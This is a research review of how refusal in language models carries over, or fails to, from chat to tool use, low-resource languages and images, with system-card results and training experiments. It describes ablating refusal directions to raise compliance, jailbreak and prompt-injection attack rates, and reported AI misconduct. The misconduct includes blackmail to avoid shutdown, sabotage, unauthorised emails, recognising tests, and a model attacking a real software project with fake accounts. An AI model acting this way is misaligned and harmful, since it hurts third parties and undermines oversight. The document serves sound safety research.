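*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that models' activations contain one direction for harmfulness and a distinct one for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. The refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. Ifebi and colleagues add that a model may still register harm during a jailbreak that stops it from refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

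Most studies of new surfaces can't separate harm from refusal so cleanly. Arditi and colleagues' formula compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, and chat models refuse most of the harmful ones, so r could track either harm or refusal. They acknowledge that r might stand for "harm" or "danger". Aziz and colleagues use essentially the same formula and call the result a harmfulness direction. *Behavior Beyond Text* also computed a direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with ones it answered. Its cosine similarity with the usual direction was 0.69 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

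In this research, "recognising harm" means only that a simple classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the model's activations. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones about yoga, the classifier may only be detecting the subject. A test is more convincing when the harmless prompts cover the same subjects as the harmful ones.

### From a refusal in chat to an unsafe tool call

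*Behavior Beyond Text* combines a matched-request experiment with measurements inside five open models. Its 2,304 prompts come from 768 requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request appears in plain chat, with tools, and with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Each field has five tools, and each tool has a fixed rule for marking calls as unsafe, for instance if a call requests protected health data or leaves out a required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools.

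The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of harmful requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat (75.3%). With tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 51.9%. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's other figures, gives the rate of unsafe calls for requests the model did not refuse in chat.

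| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often for requests that it had refused in chat, so some of the refusal carried over. The rate was half as high for Llama but only slightly lower for Qwen. Jailbreak-style pressure raised the divergence to 65.7% for Qwen and 34.7% for Mistral but did not raise it for the other three models.

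A model can have a low divergence without good judgement if it rarely uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Divergence also counts only changes for the worse, so it can't show on its own whether tools made a model more harmful overall. Gemma failed to refuse 36.7% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 17.2% of them with tools. These two rates measure different outcomes, since a chat reply can fall short of a refusal without doing much harm. The requests also differed in wording, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not.

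### Predicting unsafe calls and preventing them

The team then extracted a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts. In every model except Llama, harmful requests scored lower along this direction, on average, when the model had tools. Llama showed no reliable change.

A lower score also predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that led to an unsafe call has a lower score than a randomly chosen prompt that did not. Chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1. Some of this success may come from predicting whether the model would call any tool, because 73% to 100% of the calls for harmful requests were unsafe.

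If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. To test this, the team replaced each tool prompt's score with the score from the matching chat prompt. The table shows how many unsafe calls this reversed, and what happened when the team removed or added the direction in chat.

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused, before and after removing | Harmless chat requests refused, before and after adding | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed through a safe call |
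|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 0% → 1% | 90% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41% | 34% | 6% |

In four models, patching reversed at most about a third of the unsafe calls. It mostly worked by stopping the model from calling any tool, and 80% to 96% of the calls that the patched models still made were unsafe. Patching reversed 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls, but there were only about 39 of them, and in almost all of the reversals Gemma no longer made the call. The refusal direction seems to have more effect on whether these models call a tool than on whether the call is safe.

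The direction did not reliably control refusal even in chat. Removing it increased refusals in Qwen and Gemma, when it should have reduced them. For Gemma, the team had to adjust the direction first because removing the original produced garbled text. Adding the direction had almost no effect in Mistral or Gemma, and half of Command R's outputs were garbled after the addition, so its 41% means little.

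The choice of direction may explain some of these weak results. Arditi and colleagues accept a direction only if removing it barely changes the model's next-word predictions on harmless prompts. Only Command R's direction passed this check. Qwen and Llama had other layers that would have passed, but the team behind these results picked the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, which was always about four fifths of the way through the network. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removal reduced refusal the most. This was a middle layer in the three smaller models they studied, and removing the direction there nearly eliminated refusal in one model and cut it below 15% in the other two.

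*Behavior Beyond Text* also tested whether adding the direction could serve as a safeguard. In Mistral and Llama, adding enough of it to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87% to 90% of the calls for harmless requests. In Mistral, adding a small amount reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none was designed to be among the most capable agents of 2026.

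### Does it take more harm to trigger a refusal?

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models, including two from Google's newer Gemma 4 family. The study gave them AgentHarm's malicious tasks and changed the set-up in steps. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to call a tool |
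|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

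Instructions to behave like an agent had little effect alone. Refusal fell once the model could see the tools, even when the prompt told it to answer in words, and this step accounts for 23% to 62% of the total fall. Part of that fall may come from a change in scoring at the same step. A judge model scored the replies in the first two columns, while a program checked for harmful tool calls in the last two.

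The models' activations still contained information about harm when tools were present. A direction learned in chat separated AgentHarm's harmful tool tasks from its harmless ones with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. The harmless tasks are versions of the harmful ones, so a difference in subject is less likely to explain this result.

Rodríguez and colleagues then compared chat and tool prompts with similar harm scores. With tools, models mostly complied until the score passed a fairly high threshold, then mostly refused. In chat, they refused even at low scores. Among the third of tasks with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller for tasks with the highest scores. The researchers conclude that tools raise the level of perceived harm needed to trigger a refusal.

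*Behavior Beyond Text* instead describes a refusal signal that gets weaker. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that tools shifted the harm score, but tools shifted activations just as much along random directions. The lower scores in *Behavior Beyond Text* could therefore be a side effect of a longer prompt with different contents. The threshold account assumes that a given score means the same amount of harm with and without tools. This assumption is weak because the harm directions for chat and tools overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71. Both papers found little overlap in Llama 3.1 70B (0.26 and 0.21), so a chat direction may not measure harm well in that model's tool calls.

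The neurons involved also seem to differ partly between the two settings. In all seven models with a conventional architecture, switching off the neurons most closely tied to harm in one setting weakened the harm signal there more than switching off the neurons tied to harm in the other setting did. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, did not consistently show this pattern. Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training produced the difference.

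*Before Retrieval Begins* took a more direct approach, pushing seven models along their text-refusal direction just before they decided whether to fetch a web page. Compared with a push in a random direction, this reduced harmful fetches by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models showed no meaningful effect, in two cases because the random push alone changed their behaviour as much as possible. The strength of the push was chosen separately for each model, so the effect sizes are only a rough guide.

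Across the seven models, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* reports a similar mismatch. The share was highest in Mistral-Nemo (46.6%), the model whose calls responded most to the refusal direction. A model's text and tool calls can therefore conflict even when the same direction influences both.

### The same direction in different languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts from English into 13 other languages. When they removed the English refusal direction, models complied with harmful requests far more often in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well and usually raised compliance to around 90% or more. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance to zero in most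 languages. Yoruba was the exception, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

A shared direction doesn't explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts have more similar activations outside English, so models have trouble recognizing the harmful ones. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups form tight, distinct clusters. But the scores don't track refusal well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba, yet it complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to clusters that are compact but still poorly separated.

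Aziz and colleagues argue that the main problem is a failure to turn the detection of harm into a refusal. They learned a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in six low-resource ones. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which models refuse. Adding the direction restored much of the refusal, though lower-resource languages needed more of it. The harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, as in Wang and colleagues' study, so some of the separation could come from differences in subject between the harmful and harmless prompts.

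To correct the shift, Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that adds the direction when a prompt looks harmful and removes it when a prompt looks harmless. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2% with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, but over-refusal also rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma 2 9B, 94% of them occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful prompt harmless. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier correctly labelled the prompt harmful in 68% of failures, but the model still complied after the intervention added the direction. Llama 3.1 8B's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. Some starting points were also much worse than the averages. Before the intervention, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 5.4%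 of harmless ones, so its behaviour showed no sign that it could tell them apart.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended Wang and colleagues' test to three more languages, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

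Refusal directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik did not work even in their own languages. Removing a refusal direction should increase compliance, but removing the Tajik one left compliance in Tajik at 92%, and removing the Bashkir one reduced compliance in Bashkir to 72%. Ivanova found no useful effect even after allowing for the fact that a model that already complies with 92% of requests has little refusal left to remove. Harmful and harmless prompts also had much more similar activations in these two languages than in English or Belarusian. Recognition of harmful requests may therefore be weak in the least-resourced languages.

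Ivanova's study tested only one model, and nobody with native proficiency checked the machine translations. Ivanova counted any reply that was not a refusal as compliance, so some of the compliant replies may have been useless text. The Bashkir and English directions were most similar in layers after the one Ivanova used, so the test may have missed a signal elsewhere in the network.

The three studies are easier to reconcile if languages share a refusal direction to varying degrees. A direction extracted from English works across many languages, but has a weaker effect in those where the model rarely refuses. Those languages also provide few examples from which to extract a useful direction.

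### How images shift activations

An early explanation of why images weaken refusal was that they move a model's activations away from the region where it learned to refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other open models in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. LLaVA gave unsafe replies to 61.5% of one set of harmful requests when an image was attached, compared with 1.9% for the text alone and 5.5% when a written caption replaced the image. With a blank image instead, the rate was still 56.9%, so the content of the picture mattered little.

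Activations for prompts with and without images formed separate clusters, but this alone proves little because an image adds a lot of new input. Liu and colleagues measured how a meaningless image shifted the activations, then subtracted that shift from the activations for prompts with real images. LLaVA's unsafe rate fell to 5.4% with one correction for the whole set and 3.2% with a separate correction for each prompt, while scores on general tests fell slightly. This is good evidence that the shift contributed to LLaVA's failures. But LLaVA was built on Vicuna, which had no dedicated safety training, so it is a poor guide to models trained to refuse.

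In later studies, images didn't always weaken refusal. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested became stricter when given an image. Zhang and colleagues found that one model became stricter even when the prompt falsely claimed that an image was attached, so image features can't have caused that change.

Shayegani and colleagues studied requests whose answer is a location in an image. They measured where these requests fell along the refusal direction, on a scale where the average harmless text prompt is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. Before refusal training, harmful location requests averaged 0.08 in VisionReasoner-7B and harmless ones 0.04, so the direction barely separated them. After training, the averages were 0.49 and 0.11. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.56 for harmful requests and from 0.15 to 0.25 for harmless ones.

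VisionReasoner's starting position on the scale suggests weak recognition of harm. But the scale measures the model before it writes its reasoning, which often supported refusal on the stereotype questions. Recognition may therefore develop later in the response and still not prevent the action.

### Whether one mechanism fits tools, languages and images

Most of these results fit a description that could also explain the effect of blank images, in which the model gives each request a harm score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. In this description, low-resource languages lower the score, tools lower the score or raise the threshold, and images can raise or lower either. But a description with two adjustable quantities can fit almost any result, so the fit is weak evidence that these results share a mechanism.

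Interventions are a stricter test, and their results differ between languages, agents and images. Adding the refusal direction restored a good deal of refusal in low-resource languages, especially in Gemma 2 9B. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, four of the five models still made most of their unsafe tool calls after the chat score was restored. Switching off the neurons that Li and colleagues had linked to refusal of text removed only part of the refusal of harmful scenes.

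Results can depend as much on the model as on the surface. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction failed to produce refusal for many harmful prompts in low-resource languages, and in the tool experiment it increased harmful fetches. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews similar findings, including cases where a direction detects a property well but changing it has little or no effect on behaviour.

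The evidence is strongest for limited sharing, in which recognition of harm carries over further than refusal does. Mismatched generalization would explain this if pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm in many settings and safety training links that recognition to refusal mainly in chat. For tools, competing objectives could also explain it, since an instruction to complete a task may raise the threshold for refusing. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt reduced conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that the link was available but inactive. In Qwen3-14B, they reduced it from 63% but still left it at 39%.

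None of these experiments followed one direction in a single model across agent tasks, images and low-resource languages. That would require a multimodal model that can use tools and has some ability in low-resource languages. Researchers could extract the direction from English chat, patch the chat score into matched requests in each setting, and then check whether harmless requests still get useful answers.

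## What developers and government testers found in released models

Developers can test their commercial models in many settings before release. Some publish the results in a system card, a report on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective when the model worked through a graphical interface.

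### Misuse through a graphical interface

Anthropic audits its new models with another Claude model, an automated investigator that sets up scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The main audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 investigations. In a small pilot outside that audit, the investigator could also have Opus 4.6 operate a word processor and a spreadsheet program through the graphical interface of an isolated computer. Some kinds of misuse appeared in the pilot that were absent or much rarer in text. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas. In another, it helped with the accounts of an apparent criminal gang. Opus 4.5 behaved much the same way in the pilot.

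Anthropic describes these two cases but gives no rate, so the size of the problem is unknown. The requests also weren't matched, and the investigator could put its own files on the computer first, which may have made a harmful request look like part of ordinary work. There were failures in text too. People reading transcripts from the main audit found rare cases where Opus 4.6 gave significant help with explosives or illegal drugs because the request used scientific language.

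The same system card also reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without asking, such as sending an email that nobody had authorised. Extra instructions reduced this in coding but not in graphical interfaces, so developers can't assume that a prompt that works for one kind of agent will work for another.

### Chat scores and computer-use scores

Opus 4.6 did much better in chat than with computer tools. Anthropic has a hand-written set of 6,000 single-message prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.64% of the harmful ones. A separate test with computer tools has 112 malicious tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse of online services. The model received each task twice, once with extended thinking and once without, and refused 88.34% of the time, leaving about 26 of the 224 attempts that it did not refuse.

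The difference of 11 percentage points isn't strictly a carry-over gap, because the two tests use different requests and score responses differently. A chat reply passes if it doesn't help with the harm, even if it isn't a refusal, whereas the computer test counts refusals. Some of the computer tasks are also fairly mild, such as automatically liking videos or posting invented customer reviews.

Single messages are also the easiest form of chat, and a near-perfect score on them is a poor guide even to other kinds of chat. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that Opus 5 gave a harmless response to every single-message request about child safety. In longer conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 86%, which rose to 99% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app. The longer test uses a persistent simulated user and a different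 marking scheme, so the figures are not directly comparable with the single-message result.

The software around a model can greatly affect how often it refuses malicious coding requests. Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of 150 such requests in one test. In another, it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and refused 83.20%. With the product's system prompt and a reminder to check whether files were malicious, it refused 99.59%. Its success rate on legitimate requests also rose, from 91.75% to 95.59%, so the extra instructions did not simply make it more cautious.

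### Whether the gap narrowed

The table tracks the chat and computer-use measures through Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and the July card for Opus 5. The chat figures in both cards come from models run without a system prompt.

| Model | Card | Harmless replies to single chat messages | Malicious computer tasks refused | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 99.7% | 88.4% | 11 |
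| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 99.6% | 88.3% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May | 98.2% | 84.8% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 97.4% | 89.3% | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May | 97.2% | 93.8% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 97.5% | 81.7% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 97.1% | 85.7% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 96.7% | 84.7% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 96.3% | 93.8% | 3 |

The gap rose and fell between releases. In the Opus series it went from 11 points to 8, then 16, then 3. It had already reached 3 points in Mythos Preview, but it was 11 in that model's successor, Mythos 5. Most of the narrowing between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 came from better refusal on the computer tasks, but about one point came from a worse score in chat.

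Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 was more willing to start a task without considering whether it was harmful. For example, it tended to treat requests to collect public data as ordinary technical work. Opus 5 improved mainly on tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. Opus 4.8 refused 17 fewer attempts than Opus 4.7, but this could be due to chance because there were so few tasks and the two attempts at each were not independent. Opus 5 refused 27 more than Opus 4.8, which is harder to attribute to chance.

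A general statement about agent safety can also hide a lack of progress in one area. In its summary for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially against instructions hidden in material the agent reads. But the two models refused almost exactly the same share of malicious computer tasks.

Neither the May card nor the July card lists a repeat of the graphical-interface pilot. The 112 computer tasks also involve a graphical interface, but they can't show whether a persistent investigator would still get the same kinds of help from Opus 5. In its main audit, Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested.

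Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes two configurations of one newer model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A blocked request to Fable therefore may not show what the model would have done without them.

### How the tests changed

Part of the change in these figures comes from a change in the tests. Between February and May, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the judge of single-message replies. The old judge tended to give extreme scores, while the new one catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless. No model appears in both the February and May chat results, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from above 99% to about 98% came from the stricter judge. A stricter judge in February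 would probably have made Opus 4.6's gap look smaller.

The coding test changed even more visibly. In May, Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in Claude Code. In July, after what Anthropic calls evaluation updates, the same model scored 89.42% on a test with the same description and number of prompts. Opus 5 scored 89.00% in July, showing no improvement over Opus 4.8 on this measure. The difference between the two models was much smaller than the change in Opus 4.8's own score.

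A stronger attacker can even change which surface looks safer. Anthropic also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a harmless user. In February, an automated attacker with 200 attempts at each goal never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, but succeeded in 79% to 86% of computer-use scenarios, depending on whether thinking was on. The security company Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for coding. In May, this attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 60% to 93% of coding scenarios, while the computer-use attacker succeeded in only 7% to 21% of its scenarios. These tests don't measure whether a model refuses a user's own request, but they show that a weak test can make a surface look safe.

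Using Claude to judge Claude could also introduce bias. In February, Anthropic checked whether its models were more lenient when told that Claude had produced the behaviour they were scoring. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient. Scores from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 changed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so this bias is probably too small to explain the main results. The check did not cover other errors that a judge and a related model might share.

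### Languages, images and speech

Anthropic runs its single-message tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies 99.11% of the time in English, its lowest rate, and 99.87% in Arabic, its highest. It refused 0.37% of harmless requests in English, compared with 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi.

These rates are weak evidence about low-resource languages, because none of the seven languages is low-resource. Nawal and colleagues, for example, found a large gap between English and Igbo when they tested two older Claude models as agents. The later cards cover the same seven languages but give only the overall rate, so readers can no longer compare languages. The descriptions of the malicious computer tasks don't mention a language.

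Anthropic ran its hardest single-message test only in English. For the Opus 4.6 card, it generated 140,000 harmful and harmless prompts, made the intent of the harmful ones less obvious, and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.18% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.04% of the harmless ones. Sonnet 4.5 had refused 8.50% of those, often because it treated a detailed explanation as a sign of deception. Anthropic had dropped this test by May because recent models scored close to the maximum.

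Similar refusal rates don't guarantee similar behaviour in other respects. Anthropic asked its models politically controversial questions about four countries, in English and in a local language. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the relevant government's official position considerably more in the local language. The difference was much smaller in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributes to training aimed at this problem. It grew slightly from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

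The cards contain much less about images. Early in training, Opus 4.6 refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic traced the problem to prompts with images. The blank images that Zhang and colleagues tested had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.6. Further training reduced the problem in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic doesn't publish separate refusal rates for prompts with and without images, so the size of any remaining effect is unclear. None of the three cards lists a test of spoken requests.

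### Comparisons between developers

Developers differ in how much they disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. xAI's cards give results for both chat and agents, but from different sets of requests. A developer that publishes more tests will usually report more failures, so a longer list of problems doesn't mean a model is less safe.

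In February, Anthropic used Petri, an open-source version of its automated audit, to compare its models with those of other companies, running 362 investigations on each model. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the transcripts, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Using three judges reduces the risk of scores favouring a judge's own model family. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ranked at or near the top for safety, including low cooperation with misuse. But the published scores combine all the scenarios, so they don't show whether any model was less safe as an agent than in chat.

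In the July card's prompt injection tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had some, so the comparison may understate Opus 5's advantage. The tests don't measure how often either model would refuse a malicious user.

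### The attack on a real software project

Governments also test commercial models, sometimes with safeguards off to measure what the models can do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, its staff noticed unusual data transfers. AISI found that some agents had been targeting real people and organisations, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

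The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models (Lagonsin, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, 2026). Across ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, according to the statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The developer rejected the code, and the institute knows of no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, 2026).

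The model chose to attack this project while pursuing an assigned task. Nobody had asked it to, so the incident isn't a simple failure to refuse a harmful request. In a statement that Civil Service World quotes in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026), AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, and AISI said that the test did not reflect the model's commercial use. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the products that most people use.

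Anthropic has examined four other incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The cyber safeguards were off in those tests too, but Claude had more reason to think that its targets were imaginary, because it had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched a larger collection of transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar severity.

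### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so the results in a system card may look better than its behaviour in real use. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days, mainly to see whether it would sabotage safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned a possible test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but a model may notice a test without saying so. When AISI showed Opus 4.6 one real conversation and one simulated one, it picked out the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing.

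Anthropic tried to measure how much test awareness affects behaviour by suppressing Opus 4.6's internal representation of being in a test. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse if it were much less aware of tests, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), agreed that the effect was not yet seriously distorting the results. This supports the broad pattern in the February figures, but not conclusions about small differences between models, because newer models may recognise tests more easily or react to them differently.

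More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment whose transcripts none of their models could reliably distinguish from real use. They still list test recognition as a limitation, along with the range of scenarios they could cover.

In January 2026, Anthropic also compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in real conversations that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged. Users persuaded Opus 4.6 to cross ethical boundaries less often than they persuaded Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 did no better on this measure when Anthropic gave both models the earlier parts of other problematic conversations and generated new replies. The conversations came from the Claude website and app, so neither comparison could measure how often people had misused Opus 4.6 through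 a graphical interface.

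## Training experiments that try to close the gap

Comparing released models can show that a gap exists but seldom explains why. For example, Claude Opus 5 refused more malicious computer tasks than Opus 4.8, but the two models differ in many ways that Anthropic doesn't publish, and any of them could explain the improvement. Training experiments rule out most of these other explanations by changing only part of one model's training data, then testing the model on a language, input type or kind of task that the data did not cover. If a model trained only on English refusals starts to refuse in Slovak, refusal has carried over. If researchers have to add Slovak examples first, the model probably failed originally because its training data lacked them.

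A remedy tested in these experiments can work without revealing why the model behaved badly, because good examples may correct bad behaviour whatever its cause. The training sets being compared may also differ in size or quality, not just in format or language. Many studies train each version only once, so a chance result can look like a real effect.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude and other models sometimes did serious harm in fictional workplace scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues then looked for the cause in Claude 4's training. Their main measure averages three tests in which the model can reach its goal unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers retrained models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the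 scenarios, so the models could not have learned about the tests from pretraining.

The model chooses these harmful acts itself, so the tests are only indirect evidence about refusal.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have spread from other training, such as training in practical skills. They favour the third explanation, that safety training contained almost no tool use, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. On this account, the model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction often does.

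Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the Claude character. Researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of pretraining-style text, made up of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't written to resemble the tests. With a larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

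So text that resembles pretraining data can change how a model acts with tools. This fits the fallback hypothesis, but it doesn't prove that the original pretraining data caused the blackmail. The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. The team found that the model's behavior kept improving during further reinforcement learning, and concluded that neither safety training nor other training was the source. But that run used only harmlessness tasks, so it can't rule out damage from training in coding or other skills.

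### Near-copies of the test and advice in chat

The team first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts and kept only those in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced the rate of harmful acts only from 22% to 15%.

The team then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example replies, telling it to weigh its ethical obligations, be open about its actions and leave important decisions to people. They removed those instructions before training. The new replies more often explained why the harmful option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just ignored it. The best version cut the rate to about 3%. The team got similar results on a subset of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

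The last set was the chat-only advice on ethical dilemmas in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The table compares the results for Sonnet 4.

| Added training data | Size, in tokens | Harmful acts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
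| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in chat | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched the largest set of near-copies with one twenty-eighth of the data, but most chat data would probably not have worked as well. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Both versions had the same format and kinds of dilemma, so the quality of the replies mattered far more than whether the examples involved tools.

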